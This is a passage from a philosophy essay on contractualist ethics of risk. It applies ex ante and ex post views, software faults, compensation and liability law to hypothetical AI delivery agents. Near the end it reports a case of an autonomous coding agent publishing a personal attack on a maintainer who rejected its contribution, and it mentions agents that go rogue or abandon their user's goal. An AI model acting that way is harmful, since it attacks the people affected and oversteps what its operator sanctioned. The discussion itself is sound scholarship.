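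In Wheel, by contrast, the president has no particular person to address. If the government sacrifices Bob's leg instead, the wheel will never spin, and there will never be a fact about whose life he saved. Bob can fairly ask whose complaint outweighed his. An ex post contractualist can answer that somebody would certainly have died, which seems a weighty reason even if nobody can say who. But this is hard to describe as one person's complaint against another's, as contractualism requires.

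Steuwer adds that a Californian would not have been permitted to make Bob lose a leg to remove a 1-in-40-million risk to herself. People have to accept such risks when, for example, they call an ambulance for someone else. If she wouldn't have been permitted to protect herself this way, she has little ground for objecting that a government didn't do it for her.

He also tries to show that people care about the difference between the two kinds of probability. In a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth, Allied pilots in the South Pacific during the Second World War had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. One proposal was to choose half the pilots by lot and send them with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, so that the other half didn't have to fly. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival, but the pilots rejected it.

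Steuwer changes the story so that all the pilots take off without knowing which planes have the extra load. Each then has a 50% epistemic chance of surviving, which is better than one in four, so Frick's view may favour the plan. Steuwer thinks it is still objectionable because half of the pilots are already doomed when they take off. The original lottery gave each pilot a real chance, so he relies on Frick's decomposition test to rule it out. That test requires a separate justification for sending the chosen pilots on their missions. The example is less decisive than he suggests, because the plan would save a quarter of the pilots, and a pilot who learned that it doubled his chance of survival might well want his commanders to adopt it.

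Most ordinary risks pass Steuwer's test. When a road opens, nothing has settled which drivers will have accidents on it, so their complaints are small. The same is true of building sites and aircraft. But he has to be stricter about dangers that depend on hidden facts about people's bodies. In James's example of fluoride in the water supply, a person with a rare and undetectable sensitivity would have a complaint based on the full harm, and slightly better teeth for everyone else could not outweigh it. A vaccine against a mild illness would raise the same problem if it killed the few people with an unknown genetic condition. If it instead killed people at the same rate through random mutations, Steuwer would permit it. He accepts that the biological mechanism matters, because the random mutation gives each victim a real chance of escape.

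His view also shares some of the difficulty that Frick's has with large numbers. If the wheel drops ten balls, ten Californians will die, but each still has only a 1-in-4-million risk, and Steuwer thinks the government may save Bob's leg. He compares this to respecting a person's rights when violating them would produce a better outcome. As with rights, he thinks that if enough people would die, the government should depart from the contractualist answer.

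### Whether real chance exists

One possible objection is that if physical laws settle every event in advance, every victim is doomed, and Steuwer's view forbids as much as the strictest ex post one. He replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The exact force on a coin may determine how it lands, but nobody can choose to toss a coin with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. People can only choose to toss it, and at the level of people, coins and actions, nothing settles the result in advance.

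He supports this by pointing to sciences that use probabilities to explain events, for example to explain statistically why ice melts in water. Our ignorance could not explain why ice melts, so he thinks these probabilities describe something in the world. But not every uncertainty is a matter of chance. If a lottery prize goes to whoever has the earliest birthday in the year, the winner is already settled even if nobody knows anyone's birthday.

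The birthday lottery is a good model for some software, though Steuwer doesn't discuss any. Suppose the delivery vans' pedestrian-detection program cannot recognise a rare kind of wheelchair. Ten residents use one, and they cross the vans' routes so often that they are practically certain to be injured within a year if the agents skip the safety check. Nobody knows about the fault when the developers release the program. Each resident's epistemic risk is one in a million, so Frick would permit the fast policy if the fault was too hard to discover. On Steuwer's view, the code and training data have already determined who is in danger. Each of the ten has a complaint of 995 units, against 5 for anyone else, so the policy is wrong.

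Many software faults leave more to chance, because the code may be fixed while the weather, the traffic and a pedestrian's decision to cross the road are not. On Steuwer's view, the harm is then discounted by the remaining chance that a person with the relevant feature will suffer it. If the ten expected injuries a year all fall on a hidden group of *N* people, each member has a 10/*N* chance of losing 1,000 units, and her net complaint is 10,000/*N* − 5. This exceeds the other residents' complaint of 5 when *N* is below 1,000. So the fast policy fails if the program puts all the danger on fewer than 1,000 people, even if nobody knows who they are, and passes if it spreads the danger more widely.

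Programs that make random choices are a more difficult case. They usually compute these choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices every time. If the developers store the seed before release, and it determines which resident a van will hit, that resident resembles the loser of the birthday lottery. This comparison seems closer than one with a coin toss, because the developers can read the seed and run the program in advance to see what it will do. Someone could still object that a computer's internal calculations are as remote from human choice as the exact force on a coin.

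The developers could change the result by seeding the program from the exact moment a customer places an order. No one has placed the order yet, so the victim would have a real chance of escape, and her complaint would shrink from 995 units to almost nothing. Steuwer could say that the change gives residents something of value, because any of them might really have escaped. But a resident seems to have little reason to care about this, since she could not have known about the stored seed or avoided its results.

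### People who accept different amounts of risk

All these calculations treat a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. Many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid that risk. In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Scharding objects that the ex ante approach does not respond to such differences in attitudes to risk, so some people could reasonably reject the level of risk it permits. Scharding draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of rational choice, which allows cautious people to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify.

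This affects Rüger's opaque boxes. In a simple version of Buchak's theory, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome when valuing a gamble. For a cautious hostage, shooting at the last box is then worth (25/26)² × 10, or about 9.25, while shooting at the others is worth slightly more than 9.5. She would rather accept the probable disfigurement. If all the hostages are this cautious, the ex ante view requires sparing the person in the last box, as Rüger wants. However, the problem returns with 40 or more hostages, because even these cautious people would then prefer the villain to shoot at the last box.

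Scharding proposes to calculate the population's average risk preference and to permit only risks below the level acceptable under that average. This would set a stricter limit in a city whose residents are generally cautious, but the average can still conceal serious disagreement. Suppose that, in return for the gains from faster deliveries, nine residents in ten would accept an annual risk of injury of up to ten in a million and the rest would accept none. The average is nine in a million, so the fast policy passes easily, although a million residents would refuse it.

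It is unclear how a contractualist could answer those million people. She could reply that complaints must rest on generic reasons and that unusual caution does not count, but that would also be a reason to ignore risk preferences altogether. If a person's attitude to risk affects what others may do to her, it is hard to see why she should have to accept the average of everyone else's attitudes.

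The table below compares the main views on a policy that gives ten million people 5 units each and is expected to harm ten of them by 1,000 units each. The victims may be known in advance, already determined but unknown, or determined after the decision by independent, real chances.

| View | Known victims | Unknown but fixed victims | Victims of real chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick's ex ante view | Forbids | Permits if identifying them is impossible or too burdensome | Permits |
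| Discounting by the chance that someone will be a victim (Otsuka, Horton, Rüger) | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, but permits the same risk in a small enough population |
| Holm's ex post view | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids, unless a ban would burden someone about as seriously |
| Suikkanen's combined view | Forbids | Depends on whether we measure the risk for the hidden group or for everyone | Permits only if risks have a very high weight |
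| Steuwer's objective ex ante view | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

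## 2022: one agent's act or a policy for millions of agents

If people differ in how much risk they will accept, somebody has to decide whose attitude an AI agent should follow. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats this as part of what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility is a moral proxy, meaning it makes decisions on behalf of some human agent, and it is often unclear which one. A self-driving car might stand in for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the designers and regulators who decide how every car of its kind behaves. Thoma calls the owner a low-level agent and the designers and regulators high-level agents.

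The answer affects how we should describe the decision. The owner sees one car in one dangerous situation, while the regulator is concerned with the overall result of many thousands of cars responding to such situations in the same way. Thoma distinguishes this question from that of who is responsible. Designers could program a car according to their best guess at its owner's values and still be mostly responsible for what it does, because the owner had no control over the program.

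Some writers want owners to choose their own car's ethical settings because a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that overriding a choice is paternalistic only if the choice was the owner's to make. She finds an argument from liberal neutrality more promising. On this view, companies and governments shouldn't impose one answer on matters about which reasonable people disagree, and these seem to include attitudes to risk. But the argument is less persuasive when the risk falls on outsiders, because a cautious pedestrian and a bold van owner may reasonably disagree about how much danger is acceptable, and letting the owner decide is hardly neutral between them.

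### Thoma's two cases

Designers usually try to build agents that maximise the expected achievement of their goals. This makes the agents risk neutral, so they would always prefer a 50% chance of saving three lives to saving one life for certain. Thoma argues that whether risk neutrality is right depends on whom the agent stands in for.

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Accident 2 has the higher expected number of lives saved (1.5 rather than 1), but she thinks many people would choose Accident 1 and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

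Now suppose that a designer must make a hundred such choices at once, all the same way, and that their outcomes are independent. Always going to Accident 1 saves 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is less than 0.5%. Thoma thinks that insisting on the certain rescues would now be unreasonably cautious.

In her other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills the two people in a car coming up behind. Its passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill an expected 300 people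 and changing lanes an expected 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its owner should sometimes be cautious in cases like these, while an agent acting for its designer should be risk neutral. The owner has no reason of her own to prefer the designer's policy, because her car's odds don't change when other cars face the same choice.

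The result depends on how many choices the designer makes. Thoma thinks it would be hard to fault someone for choosing Accident 1 even if the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 were only 34%, for an expected 1.02 lives. With those odds, over a hundred choices, there would still be about a 46% chance that always going to Accident 2 would save fewer people than always going to Accident 1. The centre would need to face roughly 27,000 such choices before always going to Accident 2 was 99% likely to save more.

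### A contractualist view of the same cases

Thoma writes about risk aversion and sets aside how risk is distributed among the people affected. She calculates how many people die, but a contractualist must also ask who could object.

In the single rescue, the person at Accident 1 would certainly die if the team went elsewhere, while each person at Accident 2 would lose only a 50% chance of survival. The strongest-complaint rule therefore favours Accident 1. This is also the cautious choice, but the rule favours it because one person's complaint is the strongest, not because anyone dislikes gambling.

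If the designer chooses a policy before anyone knows who will have which accident, the ex ante view gives a different answer. Suppose that each resident has a small chance *p* of being the person at an Accident 1 and, because an Accident 2 involves three people, a chance 3*p* of being one of them. Always going to Accident 1 gives her a chance *p* of being rescued, and always going to Accident 2 gives her 3*p* × 0.5, or 1.5*p*. Everyone therefore has better prospects under the second policy.

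Frick's decomposition test conflicts with the designer's policy. When the calls come in, the person at Accident 1 again has the strongest complaint, so the test requires the centre to send its team to her. If the centre must pass the test every time, it will save 100 people instead of an expected 150, and everyone will have worse prospects than under the policy the designer wanted. Thoma's high-level agent avoids this problem because Thoma lets the designer settle all hundred choices together. An ex ante contractualist needs an argument for settling them together that does not also permit the forced medical experiments.

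In the lane case, a contractualist agrees with the risk-neutral designer even about a single choice. The person at the roadside faces a 0.3% risk and each person in the other car only 0.1%, so the car should change lanes. But if the vehicle coming up behind were a coach with 50 passengers, all of whom would die in a crash, changing lanes would be expected to kill 0.05 people, more than 16 times as many as staying in lane. The strongest-complaint rule would still favour changing lanes, because no passenger's risk is above 0.1%. Ex post views that weight a complaint by the chance that somebody will have it would also favour changing lanes, because the chance that anyone on the coach will die is still only 0.1%.

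This is a bad result, but it improves when the choice is repeated. Over 100,000 such choices, changing lanes would kill an expected 5,000 coach passengers, and staying in lane about 300 people at the roadside. On the ex ante view, anyone equally likely to be in each position would want the cars to stay in lane. On the ex post view, somebody is practically certain to die under either policy, so the strongest complaints are equal, and a contractualist who lets numbers break ties would also choose to stay in lane. Each kind of contractualist can therefore judge one car's choice differently from a policy for all the cars.

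### From one dispatch to ten million agents

In the delivery example, suppose that each agent sends out a hundred vans a year. The ten million agents then make a billion dispatches and injure about ten people. A single unchecked dispatch has a one-in-100-million chance of injuring anyone, and one agent's dispatches over a whole year have a one-in-a-million chance. Nobody could foresee a victim by looking at one dispatch or one agent, but there is a 99.995% chance that the agents together will injure at least one person that year.

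Probability-weighted ex post views reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they assess one agent's act or the policy for all the agents. The complaint against one agent's skipping the check for a year is about a millionth of 1,000 units, or 0.001, while its principal's complaint against running the check is 5, so each agent, judged on its own, may skip it. If the agents are judged together, the complaint against them is about 995, and they must all run the check.

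Considering many choices together makes caution seem unreasonable in Thoma's cases, but here it makes caution compulsory. Thoma counts total deaths, and good and bad luck tend to even out over many independent choices. On the ex post view, what matters is the worst thing that will happen to any one person, and each additional dispatch makes it more certain that the worst will happen to someone.

James made part of this point in a footnote to a 2012 article, where he remarks that a risk negligible for one driver can matter to a regulator who sees thousands of trips. The remark is also true on his own ex ante contractualist view, but for a different reason. A resident meets thousands of vans, and their tiny risks add up within her own life.

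The ex ante view therefore needs the wider perspective too. Suppose the fast policy were more dangerous, so that if every agent skipped the check, each resident would have a 1% chance of injury a year. She would gain 5 units from faster deliveries but expect to lose 10, so everyone would be better off if the agents ran the check. But a principal who tells only her own agent to skip it still gains 5 units, and she raises each other resident's expected loss by about a millionth of a unit. If we judge the agents one at a time, nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as hers. Loyal agents would do as they were asked, and all ten million principals would ask for the same thing, so every one of them would be worse off.

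Thoma discusses a similar problem with self-driving cars. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that if owners could choose their own settings, they might all pick a selfish one, even though each would prefer everybody to have a more altruistic one. Thoma thinks the two perspectives largely agree in such cases, because an owner can see that a compulsory setting would be better for her. They differ again under the original fast policy, where a compulsory check would leave every resident with slightly worse prospects. A resident therefore can't endorse the check as better for her, and only an ex post contractualist would impose it.

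### Whether an agent may rely on its own small contribution

Contractualists apply Scanlon's test to principles, so they can answer a principal who says that her agent's vans will almost certainly never hurt anyone and that other people's vans are not her concern. A principle that let her skip the check because her own contribution was tiny would let everyone else skip it too, since their contributions are just as tiny. We therefore have to justify the general permission, taking into account everyone it would harm.

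A developer is even less able to use this excuse. A human dispatcher who skips a check puts one van at issue, but a developer who removes the check makes a single decision that covers a billion dispatches a year and is almost certain to hurt somebody. Thoma notes that designers, unlike a driver in an emergency, also have time to reflect and have to be explicit about what they choose.

A program that weighs only the effects of the next dispatch would find a one-in-100-million risk each time, so every copy would always skip the check. The developer can predict this before release. To avoid the mistake, the program should treat each dispatch as settling what all the copies do in the same circumstances, and use the figures for the whole region. The developer has already faced the same question, so this requirement is not a special burden on software.

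Scanlon's argument from confinement works only if there is a reason to assess many activities together. There is a good reason to assess the delivery agents' dispatches together, because one decision settles how all the agents behave. This reason doesn't extend to assessing deliveries together with air travel, because nobody decides about both at once. Endörfer distinguishes his own routine cases from Frick's one-off, large-scale risks, but a software release can fit both descriptions, since it happens once and its effects then become part of everyday life.

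Developers could try to return the decision to principals by making the check a setting. This gives principals some control, but the developer's role is still significant. If nine principals in ten never change the setting, a developer who switches the check off by default can expect about nine injuries a year from that choice alone. Principals who switch it off themselves also bear some responsibility, although who should pay for an injury is a separate question.

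Deciding what to do is harder when no single developer is in charge. Suppose that 2,500 companies each supply agents to 4,000 principals. Each company has about a 0.4% chance of injuring anyone in a year, so the probability-weighted complaint against its policy is about 4 units, less than the 5 that each customer would give up for the check. On the ex post view, every company may therefore skip the check, while a monopolist with the same agents and customers must run it, even though breaking up the monopoly would protect no one. The sensible response is for a regulator to assess all the companies together, as James's footnote suggests, but the companies themselves have made no joint decision.

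James returned to this problem in *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017), an article mainly about financial crises. A systemic risk comes from large numbers of people acting together, perhaps without knowing it, and no one person's conduct need be dangerous. Keating, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, compares several kinds of case. A railway repeats one risk itself by running trains past the same crossing every day. A car maker builds a defect into every car, as Ford did with the Pinto's petrol tank. With climate change, innumerable people burn fuel in amounts that would be harmless if nobody else did.

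Most delivery agents are more like the Pinto than the climate, because someone designed them all. The many small companies are more like the people burning fuel. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* (2017), a reply to James, holds that people with good reason to take part in such risky activities share a responsibility to see that the risks are well regulated and fairly distributed. James thinks fairness requires taking reasonably available precautions so that each person who bears the risk can expect to gain more than they lose. This applies his ex ante view to a whole system. It would allow the 2,500 companies to skip the check, since every resident still expects to gain, but not in the dangerous version of the policy, where everyone expects to lose.

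James also argues that systemic risk can be objectionable even if it never injures anyone. In Keating's illustration, a pedestrian whom a speeding car just misses will be frightened and angry, but will then get on with her life. Someone who lives near a factory that regularly discharges a carcinogen has to live with the threat for the rest of her life, even if it never makes her ill. If she lives there because she is poor, or belongs to a group that others discriminate against, the arrangement also treats her life as less valuable than other people's. On James's view, she has a complaint that doesn't depend on the size of the expected harm. This kind of complaint wouldn't count against the fast policy while the risk is tiny and the same for everyone, but it might if the agents sent most of their unchecked vans through one poor district.

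### Faults that every copy shares

The figures so far assume that the injuries are independent. If all the agents instead share one fault that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of injuring everybody, the expected number of injuries is still ten, but the chance that anybody gets hurt falls from 99.995% to one in a million.

When a fault is completely shared, the ex ante verdict stays the same, but probability-weighted ex post views switch from forbidding the fast policy to permitting it, so the two approaches agree. Steuwer observes that in his similar case, Gas, it makes no difference whether we consider particular people or whoever turns out to be worst off, since everyone has the same fate.

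There are also cases in between. A developer might run several versions of its software, each serving a different part of the region and each with its own independent one-in-a-million chance of injuring everyone it serves. The expected number of injuries is always ten, and each resident's expected loss is always 0.001 units, but the ex post verdict depends on the number of versions:

| Independent versions | People each version serves | Chance of any injury in a year | Ex post complaint against the fast policy | Verdict, given gains of 5 units |
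|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | Permits |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Permits |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | About 10 | Forbids |
| 10 million | 1 | 99.995% | About 995 | Forbids |

On the ex post view, the policy changes from permissible to wrongful at about 5,000 versions. A developer might reasonably guard against catastrophe by using many different versions, so that no one flaw could injure everybody, but on this view that precaution can make the policy wrongful.

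The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended choosing a risk that may harm nobody over a certain harm. In an example that Steuwer discusses, one option will certainly kill exactly one person, while the other has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. Tadros would choose the second option because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid making it certain that someone will die. Steuwer replies that this gives less weight to the second death than to the first. Tadros's preference seems acceptable when one or two deaths are at stake, but it is much harder to accept when the choice is between a few certain injuries and a small chance of ten million injuries.

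The ex ante view avoids this preference for shared faults, but it is indifferent between shared faults and independent injuries, which many people would also think is a mistake. It permits both up to the same annual limit of 0.5%. At 0.49% a year, a shared fault would have about a one-in-three chance of injuring the entire region at least once in 80 years. The probability-weighted ex post view would also permit this, as would adding up everybody's gains and losses.

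Being injured along with everyone else is worse for each person than being injured alone, because the hospitals can't treat ten million people and nobody is well enough to look after an injured resident's children. If this raises each resident's loss from 1,000 units to 3,000, the fast policy is in her interest only while the annual chance of disaster is below about 0.17%. An ex ante contractualist can count this extra loss without adding together different people's complaints. But the extra loss doesn't account for the further thought that losing a whole city would be terrible in itself, which contractualists would presumably have to leave to other parts of morality.

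Both views give stranger results when removing the fault would burden only a few people. Suppose one technician could remove it by giving up a weekend, a burden of 1 unit. The fault's expected harm is 10,000 units, but no resident has a complaint larger than 0.001, so the strongest-complaint rule doesn't require him to fix it. The obvious solution is for the residents to pay him. Each resident's share would be a ten-millionth of a unit, far less than the risk removed, and everyone would be better off. This works because money can spread the burden of a lost weekend, but it wouldn't work if the technician had to lose a leg to fix the fault.

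Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, presents a case with the same structure. A philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research for a country of a hundred million people. Everyone in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe. Funding the research would halve that risk, which would save 50 lives in expectation but reduce each citizen's risk by only five in ten million. Curran argues that the citizens' claims are extremely weak on both the ex ante and the ex post view, and that people who reject adding up such claims should therefore help the patients.

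She uses this to argue against prioritizing the far future, where each person's prospects are similarly hard to improve. Someone who is confident that the research is worth funding could instead take the case as evidence against the strongest-complaint rule. A developer, unlike a philanthropist, also creates the risk itself. That may give each resident a stronger complaint, but the complaint would have to be thousands of times stronger to outweigh 5 units of gain.

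Copies that share a flaw don't always fail at the same time. Every Ford Pinto had the same petrol tank, but the tank was dangerous only in a collision, and the collisions happened at different times. A flaw in a delivery program may likewise matter only when a van reaches a particular kind of junction in heavy rain. The injuries would then happen one by one, and the early ones would give the developer information about all the other vans.

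This can change what the developer owes to residents after release. Suppose it initially estimates a 1% chance that its program contains a flaw that will injure 1,000 people a year. The expected number of injuries is again ten, and each resident's risk is one in a million. After a few injuries, the developer finds that the flaw is real. Each resident's risk is now one in 10,000, and her expected loss has risen from 0.001 units to 0.1. She would still prefer the fast policy to the checked one, but the ex ante view now requires any repair that burdens each resident by less than 0.1 units, a hundred times the earlier limit. The developer can hardly call this impractical, since it can usually send the same correction to every van at once.

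## 2025: compensation for those who are harmed

Repairing the software protects people the vans might have hit next, but doesn't help those already injured. Contractualists have written little about what others owe these people. Kumar touches on it in *Risking and Wronging*, where he argues that a principle permitting air travel is justifiable to everyone if it requires due care and gives anyone hurt in an accident a claim to compensation. In his view, the airline can owe this without having done wrong. "Compensation" here covers whatever people owe to someone harmed by an activity they were allowed to carry on.

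Endörfer finds this puzzling, because ex ante contractualism permits air travel even if nobody compensates the injured. He returns to the farmer under the flight path, now called Jeb, who loses his left arm to falling debris he could not have avoided. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Before the accident, Jeb therefore has a weaker complaint against air travel than a passenger would have against a ban, whether or not he would be compensated.

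Cai (2022) offers an explanation in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*. If people could get a similar benefit at a lower risk, anyone who bears the higher risk can reasonably reject it. Endörfer develops the point by describing two ways to improve Jeb's prospects. Inspecting aircraft makes an accident less likely, and compensation makes an accident less bad for him. Jeb can't insist on a ban on flights, but he can reject a principle that permits them without compensation if paying it would burden others very little.

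Cai defends a compensation principle on which people may impose a risk only if they guarantee its victims enough compensation to reduce the harm to a reasonable degree. Everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost. Cai points out that many of the risks covered by social insurance are by-products of the institutions a society has chosen, so the society has to justify imposing them. Most accounts of social insurance instead take the risks as given and ask whether the state should deal with them. If the same principle applies to delivery agents, then the companies that supply them and the principals who use them should pay for the injuries the agents cause.

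### Half a million dollars or fifty cents

Endörfer accepts something like this principle but argues that ex ante contractualists can't support it. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. One scheme pays that amount to each person hit by debris and nothing to anyone else. Another pays 50 cents to everyone at risk, with nothing extra for those who are hit. A one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 has an expected value of 50 cents, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer either scheme. If the unconditional payment rises to a dollar, she should prefer it, and on the ex ante view nobody could reasonably reject it. But it would be callous to tell a farmer who has just lost an arm that the dollar is all he is owed. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

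One reply is that people have a general duty to help those in serious need when they can easily do so, even if nobody has wronged them. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still goes without a working prosthesis or his lost income, although others could easily provide both. If it requires enough help to leave him as well off as the $500,000 would, it also removes his ex post complaint against air travel. Ex ante contractualists would then lose one of their main arguments, that the ex post view forbids too much.

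A generous duty to compensate would damage ex ante contractualism less than this suggests. It would answer the charge of callousness, and ex ante contractualists could still argue that ex post contractualism is too restrictive in cases where the debris kills people. They can also derive the duty from their own view. Once the debris has hit Jeb, whether to help him is a new decision about a known person. If ten million passengers share the cost, each pays five cents, and Jeb's complaint against getting nothing is far stronger than any passenger's complaint about the five cents. Under Frick's decomposition test, each step must be justifiable when someone takes it, so the passengers would have to pay even if Jeb had accepted a dollar beforehand.

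Another kind of reply is that people at risk would prefer the conditional payment from the start. Cai suggests that guaranteed compensation reduces fear. Endörfer responds that people live with tiny risks every day without much anxiety, and that a small extra payment could make up for any fear. He argues similarly that a risk-averse person may prefer insurance to 50 cents, but would prefer a guaranteed payment if it were large enough, such as $10,000.

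Paying $10,000 to everyone under a flight path would cost $100 billion, while compensating the injured would cost an expected $5 million. Endörfer notes that which scheme is cheaper in expectation depends on the figures, and that compensating the injured could turn out to be more expensive if there were unexpectedly many accidents. He also points out that contractualists have to look at what each contributor pays, not the total, and that this may be small if there are enough contributors. With a billion passengers, each would pay $100 under the first scheme and an expected half a cent under the second. Someone in Jeb's position would lose almost $10,000 in expectation if the passengers chose the cheaper scheme, so the strongest-complaint rule favours the more expensive one.

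Paying everyone 50 cents and also giving each victim $500,000 doesn't help either. Endörfer notes that this package is worth a dollar in advance, so a risk-neutral person would give up the insurance for anything over a dollar.

All these answers assume that one group pays and another receives. Endörfer says he is mainly interested in activities that benefit some people and only endanger others. The delivery example is different because everyone in the region has an agent. If the residents all paid each other a dollar, they would be back where they started, so nobody can offer them a slightly larger sum to give up their insurance. Their only choice is whether to insure one another. An injured resident who needs care and can't work will usually benefit more from a dollar than a healthy resident will. Insurance then improves everybody's prospects, and the ex ante view requires it. The callousness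 objection is therefore most serious for people who have no agent, because others could buy them off with a small payment.

### How compensation loosens the ex post view

The philosopher Robert Nozick defined full compensation for an act as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened. If Jeb is sure to get this after an injury, he has no remaining complaint about his losses. The passengers who would have to give up flying then have the strongest complaint, so the ex post view permits air travel too. Endörfer concludes that the view is much less restrictive than its critics think.

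In the delivery example, compensation worth about 990 units would reduce an injured resident's complaint from 995 units to 5, which is no stronger than an uninjured resident's complaint against the safety check. Compensating ten injuries a year would take 9,900 units, or about a thousandth of a unit for each resident. If each injury cost $500,000 to compensate, a levy of 50 cents a year on each agent would be enough to change the verdict.

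If the residents insure one another completely, the two views also set the same limit on risk. Let *r* be each person's annual chance of injury. Everyone gains 5 units and pays 1,000*r* into the pool, which fully compensates every injury, so everyone ends the year with 5 − 1,000*r*. This is positive as long as *r* is below 0.5%, which is also the ex ante limit. Insurance guarantees each person her expected outcome, so the policy is equally justifiable to her before and after the injuries.

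Compensation doesn't make every risk acceptable. Endörfer imagines a principle that lets people point a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at someone's legs, pull the trigger once and pay for any injury. Even if the payment fully made up for the harm, the victim could object to being treated this way. Kumar calls such objections intrinsic because they concern the conduct itself rather than its consequences. They apply to conduct that discriminates against people, stigmatises them or threatens their autonomy. Endörfer warns that without such objections, compensation would become, in the philosopher Peter Railton's phrase, "a toll one must pay" for pursuing one's own ends.

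If the law based compensation on lost wages, a delivery company could treat it as a toll and save money by sending unchecked vans through poor districts, where each injury would cost less. Even if every victim were fully compensated for her lost income, she could still complain that the company chose her street because she earned little.

The people who have to pay compensation can also object. On the ex post view, a very high cost to each of them counts in favour of a ban. The cost to each could be high because few people share it, because the activity injures a great many people, or because each injury is expensive to compensate.

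### Losses that money cannot make good

No payment can compensate a person for their own death. For such harms, Endörfer relies instead on his threshold of foreseeability. When each of *n* people faces a risk above roughly 1 in *n*, the victim's complaint counts in full. The risk from the flight paths is well above this threshold, since they are expected to cause ten injuries.

Whether a harm reaches the threshold also depends on the period over which the risk is measured. Suppose one in ten of the delivery injuries is fatal, so the fast policy causes one expected death a year. The chance of at least one death is about 8% in a month, 63% in a year and 99% in five years. A regulator who reviewed the policy every month would never find a death foreseeable, while one who reviewed it every five years always would. Endörfer measures Jeb's risk over a lifetime, a period in which almost any widespread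 activity will foreseeably kill somebody.

Some of these activities also save lives. Suppose that speeding ambulances will kill one pedestrian, but two patients will die if the ambulances obey the traffic rules. On each side, the strongest complaint is that someone would die. Scanlon argued in 1998 that the number of people on each side can break such a tie, because otherwise the second patient could say that her life had made no difference to the decision. Endörfer uses this argument to permit the ambulances, though he notes that not all contractualists accept it. The argument works only when the harms are of similar weight, so an ambulance may not run a red light to deliver medicine for a cold. By the same reasoning, delivery agents could skip the check for urgent insulin if this saved more people than it killed, but not for groceries.

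The ex post view still forbids the flights if falling debris would kill Jeb and a ban would deprive the passengers only of a convenience. Endörfer accepts this, and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't route aircraft over residential areas, set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths, or permit building work on which we expect somebody to die. He thinks a moral theory may reasonably demand this, since the alternative is to let people gain minor benefits through activities that they foresee will do irreversible harm to others.

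This brings back much of the restrictiveness that compensation was supposed to remove, because most activities that injure many people also kill a few, including the use of vans that hit ten pedestrians a year. Compensation helps more with agents that do only financial damage, such as by cancelling a stranger's booking or sending a payment to the wrong account. Money can usually make up for such losses completely, so an ex post contractualist could allow these agents to take considerable risks as long as the victims get paid.

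### Who has to pay

It is currently unclear whether people harmed by AI agents in the United States will be compensated. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules. Experts warned that existing law might not cover agents that go rogue, and members of Congress were drafting bills. In December, Rossini (2026) still found important gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

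The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, gives outsiders some protection. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how it works for human agents. If an agent says whom she represents and makes a contract within her authority, the contract binds her principal. It can bind him even when she exceeds her authority, if he let her appear to have more, for example by giving her a senior title and a business card. The outsider can also sue an agent who exceeds her authority. Without such rules, principals could keep the profits from their agents' dealings and disown the losses, and few people would want to deal with agents.

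These rules apply only partly to AI agents. As Riedl and Desai point out, nobody can fine or imprison software, so the outsider has one fewer party to sue. The rules also mainly protect people who do business with an agent, such as a restaurant that accepts its booking. A pedestrian has made no agreement with the agent that dispatched the van, so she has to rely on tort law, which decides when people must pay for injuries they cause.

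*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) proposes dividing this liability among the user, the company that deploys the agent and the developer. When a user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Liability then falls on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether to an employee who leaves work to pursue his own business. The employer is not liable for what that employee does. In this case the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had taken reasonable care.

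One of Yao's cases involves an outsider, a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to find bugs, respond to people and write a blog, and did not review the post. On Yao's approach, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy he knowingly granted and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may be primarily liable if its system could publish such a post without review.

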